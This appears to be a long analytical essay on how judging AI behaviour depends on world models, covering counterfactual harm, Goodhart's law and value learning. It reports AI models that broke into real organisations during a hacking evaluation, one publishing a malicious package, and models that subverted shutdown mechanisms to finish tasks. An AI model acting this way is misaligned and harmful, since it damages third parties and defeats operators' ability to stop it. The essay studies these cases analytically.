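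Suppose a foreman then arrives who saw the miners go into A. "No," he tells the rescuers, "you ought to block A." They will probably agree and take back what they said before. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this is hard to explain if "ought" simply means "best given what the agent knows". On that view, the rescuers' earlier statement was true and the foreman hasn't contradicted it.

The two judgements use different readings of "ought", one objective and one subjective. According to *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the objective "ought" picks out the best decision, the one an ideal observer would advise and hope for. The subjective "ought" picks out the most sensible decision on the evidence available, and someone who departs from it shows a failing as an agent. In Kratzer's terms, the two readings have different modal bases, meaning that they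 take different facts into account. If the rescuers had blocked A before the foreman arrived, they would have done what he was about to advise, but they would still have been reckless.

*Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* gives the example of a doctor whose patient would recover if she gave him a certain drug, although all her evidence suggests that it would kill him. Objectivists hold that she ought to give it, and perspectivists that she ought not to. Kiesewetter, in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, accepts that it may be useful to distinguish several senses of "ought", but thinks a real question remains. When the doctor asks "What ought I to do?", she is deciding whether to give the drug, and a separate answer for each sense of "ought" doesn't settle that.

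People who judge an AI afterwards have it easier than the doctor, because they can ask several questions and accept a different answer to each. The user deserves an apology if her report is gone, but whether she should keep using the assistant depends more on how it decides what to delete. A single result can be a poor guide to that. A rescuer who guesses shaft A and is lucky saves ten miners, one more than a careful colleague would have saved. Over a hundred such floods, however, the gambler would save about 500 people out of a thousand and the careful rescuer 900.

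### Real companies that AI models took for part of an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes AI systems that acted on a false picture of their surroundings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing their hacking skills with an outside partner, Irregular. In each exercise, a model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems, affecting three organisations in total.

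The table follows Anthropic's account of what each model took its target to be.

| Model | What it took its target to be | Signs that the target was real | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company it was supposed to attack, which was fictional but shared its name with a real one | In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real | Continued the attack |
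| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A simulated copy of a public software registry | It reasoned early on that publishing there would be a real attack if the internet was real, then decided that it was in a simulation | Published a malicious software package |
| An internal research model (one run) | Simulated machines belonging to the exercise | It noticed that a machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise | Stopped |

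The Opus 4.7 runs did the most serious damage. They extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The Mythos 5 package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company the model hadn't known existed, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

Anthropic concludes that the line between an aligned action and a harmful one depends on how the model understands its situation. That is plausible for "aligned", because the instructions were to attack a fictional company, and a model that believed it was doing so was trying to follow them. The claim is much less plausible for "harmful", since an intruder's belief that a company is fictional does not reduce the damage to that company when its credentials leak.

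What the models took their targets to be matters more for predicting what they will do next. If a model attacks only what it takes for a practice target, then properly sealed test environments should prevent most repeats. If it goes on attacking a company that it knows to be real and outside the exercise, sealing the test environment leaves the larger problem in place. The research model looks like the first kind, since it stopped without prompting when it concluded that its target was real. (It had already scanned about 9,000 targets by then, and Anthropic thinks it went too far before stopping.)

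Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic reported no such reasoning for the other two when it described the incident, but later wrote that whenever a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it assumed that this was part of the challenge. If Opus 4.7 assumed this in all four runs, it misunderstood what the exercise allowed, but if it did so in only two, the other two are more worrying.

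Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It also warns against drawing much from the differences between the models, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The evidence for what the models believed is mostly their written reasoning, which may leave out some of what drove their behaviour. Anthropic is also judging its own products. At the time of publication, it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and would have access to all the transcripts.

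### When ignorance is no excuse

A driver who changes lanes without checking his mirror can't defend himself by saying he believed the lane was empty. He did believe it, and changing lanes was sensible given that belief. His fault came a moment earlier, when he knew there might be a car and didn't look.

The miners' rescuers could be at fault in the same way. Suppose they could have telephoned the foreman before the water rose, but didn't bother. Blocking neither shaft is still the best choice given what they know, but the call would have let them save ten miners instead of nine. Even judged by the evidence they had, they were wrong not to call.

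Mythos 5 seems to be a case of this kind. In its reasoning, it had raised the possibility that it was on the real internet, where publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed that possibility on weak grounds. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the systems' genuine security certificates, and it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged, though the date was correct. When automated scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise and didn't reconsider whether it was on the real internet. Anthropic judged that the lengths the model went to in order to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what it believed about its environment.

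One can defend that verdict without claiming that the model should have known the truth. Suppose that finding the flag is worth 1 and that releasing malicious software to real users costs 1,000. Both numbers are invented. If the model gives probability $q$ to the registry being real, publishing is worth

$$1 - 1000q$$

on average, which is negative once $q$ exceeds one in a thousand. The model could have been almost certain that it was in a simulation, and publishing would still have been a bad bet. As with the miners, what matters is how the probabilities weigh against the stakes, so being probably right isn't enough.

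The model has a partial defence. Its prompt stated that there was no internet access, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance is weak evidence that it is real. A model that stopped at every slight doubt would be of little use in such tests. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

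Anthropic and Irregular also didn't know about the misconfiguration. Anthropic lists several ways they could have found it, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests. It has chosen to approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

The argument from avoidable ignorance needs a limit, because more checking would have prevented almost any mistake. A driver has to check his mirror but doesn't have to get out and walk round the car. How much checking was reasonable depends on how much time and effort it takes and what might go wrong, and the judge has to estimate both. The verdict therefore depends partly on the judge's model of the world, even when it is supposed to depend on what the agent knew.

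### Resisting shutdown, or misreading the instructions

An AI can also be wrong about what its instructions mean. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team re-examined a Palisade Research test in which AI models had sometimes resisted being shut down. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* analysed Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and traced the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal, rather than to ignoring instructions in order to preserve itself. When the researchers stated explicitly in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

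This is evidence against a strong drive to survive, since we would expect such a drive to persist under a clearer prompt. It doesn't establish that ambiguity is the whole explanation. In the LessWrong discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter proposed that the model notices that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but doesn't find this a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction. A clear instruction would end the resistance under that explanation too, so the experiment can't distinguish it from ambiguity. Another participant replied that resisting shutdown to finish the current task is different from resisting it because survival is useful for goals in general, and saw little evidence here of the second.

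A much larger set of experiments partly supports the explanation based on instructions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. But the models were consistently less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put the rules that are meant to take precedence. If the models had only been unsure which instruction mattered more, one would have expected them to obey it more often there.

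In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's developers don't share, for reading human-like motives into behaviour too quickly. They compared this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied heavily on striking anecdotes. Their criticism also applies to the world model of whoever judges an AI's behaviour. A judge can describe the same run with the more dramatic "it tried to stay alive" or with "it tried to finish the job".

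An operator who wanted the system off and found it still running has a legitimate complaint, whether the cause was unclear instructions or the model's pursuit of its own survival. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the instructions were unclear, she can rewrite them, though she can't foresee every case in which a future instruction will be unclear. If the model pursues its own survival whenever nobody has explicitly forbidden it, rewriting one prompt will do little to prevent the same behaviour under the next.

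### Two treatments that each cure half the patients

Somebody can check whether the file was the only copy and whether the company was real. But the amount of harm an action does can also depend on something no experiment reveals. Suppose a hospital has an old and a new treatment for a fatal disease, and each cures half the patients in large trials. An AI that manages the hospital's prescriptions switches everyone from the old treatment to the new one. How many patients does it harm?

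If the same patients would recover on either treatment because they are stronger than the rest, the switch harms nobody, since everyone who dies on the new treatment would have died on the old one too. But if the old treatment works only for people with a certain gene, and the new one only for people without it, the switch harms half the patients, who would have lived on the old treatment, and saves the other half. The trial results are the same in both cases, because each patient receives only one treatment and nobody sees what the other would have done.

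A structural causal model makes the difference explicit because its equations determine how each variable gets its value, and so what would have happened if something had been different. Let $U$ be a hidden fact about the patient that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $Y$ be 1 if she recovers and 0 if she dies.

| | Old treatment | New treatment | Cured by each | Harmed by the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
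| Same patients recover | $Y = U$ | $Y = U$ | 50% | 0% |
| Different patients recover | $Y = U$ | $Y = 1 - U$ | 50% | 50% |

*Counterfactual harm* is the probability that a person would have done well under a default decision, $d_0$, but does badly under the chosen one, $d_1$:

$$h = P(Y_{d_0} = 1,\; Y_{d_1} = 0),$$

where $Y_d$ is the outcome she would have if the decision were $d$. Trials supply the two cure rates, $p_0$ for the default and $p_1$ for the chosen treatment. They don't supply $b$, the share of patients who would recover on both. The patients harmed are those who would recover on the default but not on both, so

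$$h = p_0 - b.$$

The share who would recover on both can't be larger than either cure rate, so $b$ is at most $\min(p_0, p_1)$. It also can't be smaller than $p_0 + p_1 - 1$, because if 80 percent recover on one treatment and 70 percent on the other, at least 50 percent must be in both groups. And it can't be negative. Putting these limits into the equation for $h$ gives

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1).$$

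Without further assumptions, the cure rates can't narrow this range, since for every value in it there is some causal model that fits.

| Cured by default | Cured by chosen treatment | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Two treatments that each cure half the patients are the worst case, because no other pair of cure rates leaves so wide a range.

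The two models of the hospital give the same probability to every observable event under either treatment, so this is interpretive dependence as defined here. The case is unusual because nobody disputes what the patients want. The models differ on what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment.

More data can make part of the question factual. Suppose the hospital starts testing for the gene and finds that 90 percent of carriers recover on the old treatment and 10 percent on the new, while for other patients the rates are reversed. If half the patients are carriers, each treatment still cures half of all patients. But these rates imply that switching everyone to the new treatment harms between 80 and 90 percent of carriers and at most 10 percent of the others, or 40 to 50 percent of all patients. With the test results, the AI could instead cure 90 percent of patients by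 giving carriers the old treatment and everyone else the new one.

Without the test, every patient had the same 50 percent chance before and after the switch, so relative to what anybody knew, none of them had a reason to object. One might therefore doubt that the harm matters. But an ideal observer, who could see which patients would recover on which treatment, might still see the decision kill half of them and save the other half. Counterfactual harm measures what such an observer would see, even if nobody at the hospital could have acted on it.

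### What behaviour reveals about the harm an AI expects

An AI that chooses treatments may have its own causal model, and it would be useful to know how much harm it expects to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* what an observer can learn about this from the AI's behaviour alone. They assume that the AI chooses whatever has the best expected result under some structural causal model, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the environment where people have watched it.

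In their medical example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. Blood pressure takes one of two values, and types 1 and 4 naturally have the same one. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all the blood pressure of types 1 and 4. The table compares two causal models the AI might have.

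| Patient type | Observed so far: recovers on | First model, with second drug: recovers on | Second model, with second drug: recovers on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | 1 only | Neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Neither | 1 only | 0 only |
| Cure rate, treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Cure rate, treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

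Both models fit everything anyone has observed. But with the second drug, an AI that uses the first model will give treatment 1, and an AI that uses the second model will give treatment 0. An observer can't tell which to expect. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the AI might rate treatment 1 as much as 80 percentage points better than treatment 0, or as much as 40 points worse. Watching the AI in more environments can narrow the range. If the observer knows only that something about the new patients is different, and not how, the AI's past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

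This uncertainty is factual, because a trial of the second drug would show which model was right. It would not show how many patients a treatment harms, for the same reason that the hospital's earlier trials didn't. A grounded AI's beliefs about cure rates are correct, so the limits on $h$ also apply to the harm that the AI *expects*. If two treatments each cure half of patients, an AI that thinks it is harming nobody could behave exactly like one that thinks it is harming half its patients.

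*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot and colleagues, states a theorem about this, but the printed limits do not fit the paper's own definition of harm. Both the preprint and the published version give limits of $\max(0, p_0 + p_1 - 1)$ and $\min(p_0, p_1)$, which are the limits on $b$, the share of people who would do well under both decisions. If two treatments each cure half of patients, the printed and correct limits agree, so the error is easy to miss. If each cures 90 percent, the printed limits imply that switching harms at least 80 percent of patients, although only 10 percent fail to recover. The proof correctly reduces harm to the probability of doing well under the default and badly under the chosen decision, which gives the limits derived above. With this correction, the paper's conclusion still holds that roughly how much harm an AI expects to do can be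 inferred from its behaviour.

An observer can learn far less from behaviour about whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, at least on one common definition. A decision is *counterfactually fair* to a person if the result would have been the same had she belonged to another group. Suppose an AI gives out loans, and results for applicants from the north of a city average 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's fairness gap is the average it thinks these applicants would have had if they had come from the south, minus 0.7. That hypothetical average could be anything from 0 to 1, so the gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of observed behaviour narrows this range. Because the range always includes zero, an observer can never conclude that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, and because it is always one unit wide, she can't conclude that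 the AI believes they are close to fair either.

The observer can learn more under a different definition, *direct discrimination*, which compares the average result if everyone had the same circumstances and came from the south with the average if everyone had those circumstances and came from the north. Suppose all the applicants have the same circumstances, half come from each side of the city, and results average 0.9 for the south and 0.1 for the north. By Bellot and colleagues' formula, the gap in the south's favour is then between −0.1 and 0.9, which nearly rules out discrimination against the south. Without the data, the gap could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. How much an observer can learn about an AI's fairness therefore depends partly on which hypothetical question she asks.

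She could also ask the AI. Bellot and colleagues leave out what an AI says about its own decisions, because its words may not match what it does. Anthropic's account of the intrusions relies on such statements, which were useful because no one could have told from the attacks alone which targets the models took to be simulated.

### Worse off than what?

The definition of counterfactual harm compares a decision with a default, so someone has to choose the default. For example, an AI might prescribe a treatment that cures 50 percent of patients. Without treatment, 10 percent would recover, and a newer treatment that the hospital also stocks cures 90 percent.

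| Default for comparison | Cured by default | Share of patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 10% | 0% to 10% |
| The same treatment | 50% | 0% |
| The newer treatment | 90% | 40% to 50% |

So the same prescription harms at most a tenth of the patients or at least two fifths of them, depending on the default it is compared with. Most people would choose the newer treatment as the default if it was available and affordable, and no treatment if the AI was working in a field clinic that had no other treatment to give. That choice depends on what they think the AI owed its patients, which the cure rates don't show. The choice is easier for the intrusions, because almost everyone would compare a break-in with staying out.

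In other cases, what would otherwise have happened seems irrelevant to whether the AI did harm. Suppose the assistant deletes the user's only copy of her report one minute before the disk fails. She would have lost the file anyway, so on the counterfactual definition the assistant did her no harm. Bellot and colleagues contrast this definition with a causal one from Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2022), on which a decision harms someone if it is a cause of harm to her. The deletion would presumably count, since it destroyed the report. The causal definition fits the common view that the disk's failure doesn't excuse the deletion, but it requires its own account of what makes something a cause.

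Both definitions also depend on which variables the world model contains. Suppose the hospital's two treatments cure exactly the same patients, but the new one leaves a tenth of them deaf. A model whose only variable is "cured" shows no harm from the switch, whatever the default. Adding a variable for hearing reveals the harm. Similarly, someone who checks only whether a company's website stayed up might find that the Opus 4.7 intrusions did no harm. If they also consider who can read the company's database, they will count the harm from the moment Opus 4.7 gained access, before anyone misuses the data.

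## When models of a person's values disagree, is one of them correct?

The hospital's model had no variable for hearing. Adding one is enough to reveal the harm, because nobody doubts that patients want to hear. But reasonable models of a person can also differ on what he wants, and then adding a variable may not help.

A retired man goes for a walk most days, and an AI assistant plans his routes. He might want to cover a long distance, to see good views, or to be pleasantly tired by supper. Two years of records fit all three models, because the longer walks around his village also climb to better views and tire him more. The table gives each model's score out of ten for some walks, using invented numbers.

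| Walk | He wants distance | He wants views | He wants to be pleasantly tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km round the block | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 km over one hill | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 12 km over two hills | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 40 km along a ring road | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Cable car to a summit | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The assistant doesn't need to know which model is right for the walks he usually takes, but it does for the ring road and the cable car. Steiner defines the *domain of validity* of models of a person's values as the range of situations in which reasonable models roughly agree. One could instead set a limit for each model separately, as physicists do when they warn against using Newton's mechanics near the speed of light. Steiner finds that approach simple, but clumsy in abstract arguments. He would compare many models and trust them less the more they disagree.

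Some of the disagreement in the table is factual. If the model on which the man wants distance above all is right, he should accept the ring road when the assistant offers it. If he refuses, that model was wrong. The harder cases are those in which two models always predict the same behaviour but imply quite different preferences. Steiner counts those situations as outside the domain too. Reasonable models of the smoker agree about her dinner but disagree about her cigarettes, so even her ordinary evening is partly outside the domain.

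### Goodhart's law without a true goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimisation separates a proxy from its goal. Steiner calls this kind of account Absolute Goodhart, because it compares the proxy with a fixed standard. His own version, Relative Goodhart, replaces the proxy with one model of a person's values and the goal with other reasonable models, especially those that people find obvious when they discuss the matter.

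| Mechanism | With a true goal | With other reasonable models |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high proxy score is partly noise, so the result is worse than the score suggests | A high score on one model partly reflects that model's peculiarities, so the others score the choice lower |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal | Extreme scores occur in conditions where models that used to agree come apart |
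| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal | Someone satisfies one modelled preference in a way that doesn't affect a related one |
| Adversarial | An agent with other aims exploits the gap between proxy and goal | An agent with other aims exploits the gap between the chosen model and the rest |

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as the goal plus random noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, a walk that scores 3 on the proxy has an expected true value of only 1.5, because on average half of its score is noise. They consider this shortfall unavoidable with any inexact measure.

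For the relative version, write two models as $A = S + a$ and $B = S + b$, where $S$ is what they have in common and $a$ and $b$ are peculiar to each. If these three parts are independent, average 0 and vary equally, then

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid A = 3] = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,B)}{\text{Var}(A)} \times 3 = \tfrac12 \times 3 = 1.5.$$

The answer is the same, but neither model has to be the true one. If we chose by $B$, the score under $A$ would fall short by just as much. The effect isn't harmful in itself, because 1.5 is still better than the average walk. It becomes more worrying if one model's scores vary much more in some places than in others, because an optimiser will favour those places. Steiner notes that this makes the regressional mechanism look a lot like the extremal one.

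Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes of extremal effects. A formula fitted to a narrow range may leave out terms that matter outside it, or the underlying process may change, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The ring road is an extremal case for the walker. If he has a true goal, at least two of the three models are wrong there. In the relative version, each model may have fairly summarized his walks near home, but the summaries no longer match at 40 km.

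Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest causal example is a teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering them. Suppose the walker has a step counter, and one model describes him as wanting a high count while another describes him as wanting to walk. Walking raises the count, but the assistant could also raise it by strapping the counter to a dog, which would satisfy only the first preference. Steiner adds a related problem with models at different levels of detail. If a detailed model describes the man as wanting a raised heart rate, an injection might satisfy that preference, even though a coarser model describes him as wanting to go for a walk.

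The adversarial mechanism requires someone else with an interest in the result. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. In the relative version, a café owner on the ring road might learn that the assistant plans by distance and publish longer and longer routes past his door. This type is defined by agents rather than statistics, unlike the regressional and extremal types. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* mentions an earlier, tentative objection to this but mostly drops it, since Goodhart's law has many sides. The types overlap, because the café owner is using an extremal effect, and Manheim and Garrabrant treat other agents as working through the other mechanisms.

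### Is the relative version easier to solve?

Steiner thinks the change of standard is a great opportunity. Nobody knows a person's true values, so we can't measure how far an AI has strayed from them. He argues that when we compare models with each other instead, everything we compare is knowable. For example, the assistant can work out all three scores for the ring road before the man sets off.

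The mathematics of Goodhart's law supports him to some extent, because it rarely needs the standard to be true. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies an agent with limited resources whose proxy ignores some features that matter. In his simplest example, the features are happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. True utility is $x + y$, and resources limit the world to states where

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x, y \ge 0.$$

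Suppose the world starts at $(3, 3)$, with a utility of 6. An agent that maximises happiness alone will push it to about $(4.25, 0)$, where utility is 4.25. The general theorem is that maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value. The proof would still hold if we called $x$ one model of a person's values and $x + y$ another, and left open whether either was correct. Neth also notes that his argument doesn't need a unique utility function, since rescaling the function or adding a constant doesn't affect the argument.

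The same example shows that leaving something out isn't always harmful. If the world starts at $(2, 2)$, with a utility of 4, maximising happiness alone raises utility to 4.25. One has to compare the two functions to tell whether an omission is harmful.

The comparison is possible only for models somebody has thought of. Perhaps the man walks over the second hill because an old friend lives there, and none of the three models includes the friend. They could all give a high score to a new route over two other hills, even though he would hate it. The missing model is as unknown as his true values were supposed to be. Listing every reasonable model would fix this, but Steiner has no definition of "reasonable" that would let anyone write the list.

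Scores from different models also need a common scale before they can be compared. Multiplying every distance score by a hundred would leave the ranking of walks by distance unchanged, so rankings alone can't determine how a 10 for distance compares with a 10 for views. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner lists comparing preferences across different ontologies as an unsolved problem.

Getting this advantage doesn't require giving up on true values. *All I know is Goodhart* assumes there is a real objective and claims that an AI can reduce or remove Goodhart effects by using everything it knows about its own uncertainty. An assistant that believed exactly one of the three models was true, without knowing which, could calculate the same scores and notice the same disagreement about the ring road. Having a list of candidate models makes the problem manageable, whether or not one of them is true.

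Whether one model is correct affects how one regards strange situations in which a single model gives an enormous score. Anyone who believes in a true model has to allow that this might be the true one and that the situation might be wonderful. Steiner rejects this possibility. He thinks that where models of our preferences all start to disagree, the idea that we have preferences is breaking down, and that we have reason to stay away. In the discussion under that post, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, pointed out that staying away isn't always possible, because the future will differ from the past whatever we do, especially if AIs invent new technologies.

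### When the concepts stop fitting

The models of the walker disagree about what he wants, but they all use concepts he would understand. New technology or new science can also cause a person's concepts to break down, which Armstrong calls *model splintering*. When people replace one imperfect model of the world with another, features that always occurred together may stop doing so, and then there are several natural ways to apply an old value in the new model. Steiner quotes Armstrong's remark that Goodhart's law is model splintering for values.

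Suppose a woman wants as few people as possible to die, and has an AI manage her giving. Engineers then learn to copy minds, which nobody can do today, by scanning a brain in full detail and running it on a computer. Her value is about persons, and "person" could now mean at least three things: a living human body; each running mind, including the original brain; or a particular character and set of memories, however many copies of it are running. The table counts the deaths under each reading.

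| What happens to Ben | Living body | Each running mind | Character and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| He dies in a car crash, and nobody has copied him | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A scan destroys his body, and one copy starts up | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| He lives on, and someone runs a copy for a minute and deletes it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| His body is long dead, 1,000 identical copies are running, and someone deletes 999 | 0 | 999 | 0 |
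| Someone deletes the last copy as well | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before anyone could copy a mind, every death was like the car crash, and the three readings always gave the same answer. Now they give different answers, though they can still match on every observable event. The judgement depends on how we interpret her values, and we couldn't tell from any record of her past giving which reading she had in mind, because she never had to choose between them.

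An AI that optimised for one reading could produce an outcome that is very odd on the others. Suppose she also wants there to be more happy people. If each running mind counts as a person, the easiest way to satisfy her may be to run the same cheerful mind a million times. On the other two readings, this adds at most one person.

The AI could ask her, but her answer might depend on the example she hears. She might say that copies count after hearing about one that begged not to be deleted, and that they don't after hearing about a thousand running in lockstep. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* describes how an AI can go wrong by assuming that people know the answer. A person might say that he really wants money, and confirm it when the AI asks whether he is sure. An AI that assumes he knows his own reward function will maximise his money. One that assumes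 he has only partial models, each reliable in familiar situations, will ask what he would think if he had plenty of money but couldn't buy anything and everyone despised him.

That is good advice, but it doesn't decide between Steiner and his critics. Asking further questions makes sense whether the person has true values but reports them badly or forms new values partly by answering.

In a 2011 paper, Peter de Blanc used the term *ontological crisis* for the problem an agent faces when its goal is defined in its old world model and it adopts a better one, which may not contain the things the goal was about. He proposed translating the goal by matching states in the old model to states in the new one that respond as similarly as possible to the agent's actions. For example, a cleaning robot that modelled a floor as ten large squares may discover that the floor is really fifty small ones.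 The robot can match each large square to the small ones that behave in the same way when it moves or sucks up dirt, and keep its goal of a clean floor.

Matching by behaviour works less well for persons. A copy of Ben answers questions and remembers his childhood just as Ben would, so its behaviour gives little help in deciding whether it is a second person. The old model also had no action for copying a person, so there is no earlier response to preserve. Even a translation that is right nearly everywhere may not be safe, because an AI that searches a vast range of plans may find the one bad outcome that translates into something good.

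John Wentworth's *pointers problem*, from 2020, shows why the translation matters even when nothing dramatic has changed. People want things that exist as variables in their own models of the world, and they never observe many of those variables directly. The woman wants Ben to be alive, which is different from wanting messages that seem to come from him. An AI that acts for her has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to her idea of Ben. Sometimes there is nothing to find, and if somebody wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace but there are no ghosts, it is unclear how an AI could help.

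### Is there a correct model that is hard to find?

An AI might never have the right model of someone's values, either because a correct model exists but nobody can identify it, or because no correct model exists. Evidence that nobody can identify a correct model can easily look like evidence that there isn't one.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, made this objection to Steiner's opening post. He argued that the choices Steiner lists only make it difficult to infer someone's preferences, and that none of them makes it impossible for a good set of values to exist. He granted that no simple model predicts a person perfectly, but said that this is true of almost anything. He thought the more interesting claim would be that no set of beliefs and desires comes close, and he didn't think the post had argued for it. Steiner accepted that he needed to be clearer about what he was claiming.

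Shimi's point is correct, and it applies beyond that list. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that the same behaviour fits opposite reward functions is also about access, since something other than behaviour might still decide between them. *Goodhart: Endgame* makes a stronger claim, that even the exact state of Steiner's brain would leave room for different inferences about what he wants. If that is right, no further discovery could settle the disagreement, so the claim is about truth. But Steiner mostly asserts this, and brain science might well find that some interpretations of what the smoker wants match nothing that happens in her brain.

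Shimi also argued that Goodhart's law doesn't depend on true values existing. He sees it as an impossibility result, which is stronger the more its assumptions favour the person trying to solve the problem. He thought that if proxies fail even when there are true values to aim at, the difficulty remains when there are none, and may get worse. This follows only if true values make the task easier. They give the AI something definite to learn, but they also make every deviation an error. Steiner's range of acceptable values is an easier target because the AI can deviate somewhat and still be within it.

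A broad range of reasonable models is less reassuring when it includes opposite verdicts, because anything the AI did about the thousand copies of Ben would be acceptable under some reasonable model. Steiner describes an AI that settles every evenly balanced moral question in whichever way produces the most paperclips. He agrees that this seems bad, even though no single choice is clearly wrong.

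One reader suggested that there could still be a correct answer if it depended on circumstances. He might prefer apples in the environment in which humans evolved and Doritos in the modern one, and these preferences don't conflict as long as the AI checks which environment he is in before choosing his food. If he also has preferences about which environment to be in, the AI can take him there. Steiner answered that people don't have coherent preferences even within one environment, so building up a person's values from smaller, local sets leaves the same problem within the smallest set. The smoker's preferences, for example, conflict even though her circumstances stay the same all week.

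Wentworth argued more strongly for the realist view in a discussion with Steiner. He agreed that we can describe the same physical system as wanting different things at different levels of detail, but denied that this leaves "human values" without a definite meaning. Suppose he programs a robot with a utility function. Someone who studied its circuits might attribute different goals to it than someone who studied its code, and neither would find a goal among its atoms. Yet "the utility function I programmed into the robot" still refers to one particular thing.

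It is true that having many descriptions doesn't logically rule out one of them being correct. But the robot has a programmer whose choice settles what the phrase refers to, and nobody wrote a utility function into a human being. The example shows that there could be a fact about human values, but it gives no reason to think there is one.

Steiner's own analogy also has a weakness. He compared human values to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more exact, and it would be silly to ask which is the true one. But pi exists, and 355/113 is closer to it. The comparison works only if pi corresponds to the whole of a person's behaviour, which the models approximate, and not to a set of values.

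Wentworth has also argued that values may look messy only because nobody has found the right concept yet. As a student, he thought biology was inherently messy, but he later decided he was wrong. He also gives the example of nails, whose economic value depends on countless details. Yet a competitive market with a good record of sellers' reputations leads manufacturers to make valuable nails, and economists can state the conditions under which it won't. So our failure to find a neat account of values is weak evidence that there isn't one.

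Byrnes sided with Steiner. He expects that scientists will eventually be able to write down the brain's learning algorithm, and he is comfortable referring to "Steve's preferences right now". But those preferences are inconsistent, easy to manipulate and unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so an AI that knew all about them would still need someone to specify what it should do. That is a question about what ought to happen, which people would answer using the same messy preferences.

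The realist has a more everyday argument. A woman may train as a lawyer for six years and then realise that she never wanted to be one and was trying to please her father. To say she "realised" this suggests that she was wrong before, and that an AI that had helped her through law school would have been wrong too. If values were only whatever reasonable models agree on, it would be hard to explain how everybody's model, including her own, could be mistaken. Steiner can reply that her relief on leaving was new evidence that one model of her predicted better than the other, which is an ordinary factual discovery. That reply works in many cases, but not when two models predict the relief equally well.

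Realism is easier to defend if it appeals to *extrapolated volition*. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. On this view, the correct answer about the copies of Ben is the opinion the woman would reach if she learned how copying works and thought about it for fifty years. All of today's models might be wrong about that opinion. Its existence doesn't require a utility function hidden in her head now. Asked how his view related to this proposal, Steiner said that the proposal does not describe a utility function and is "mostly poetry".

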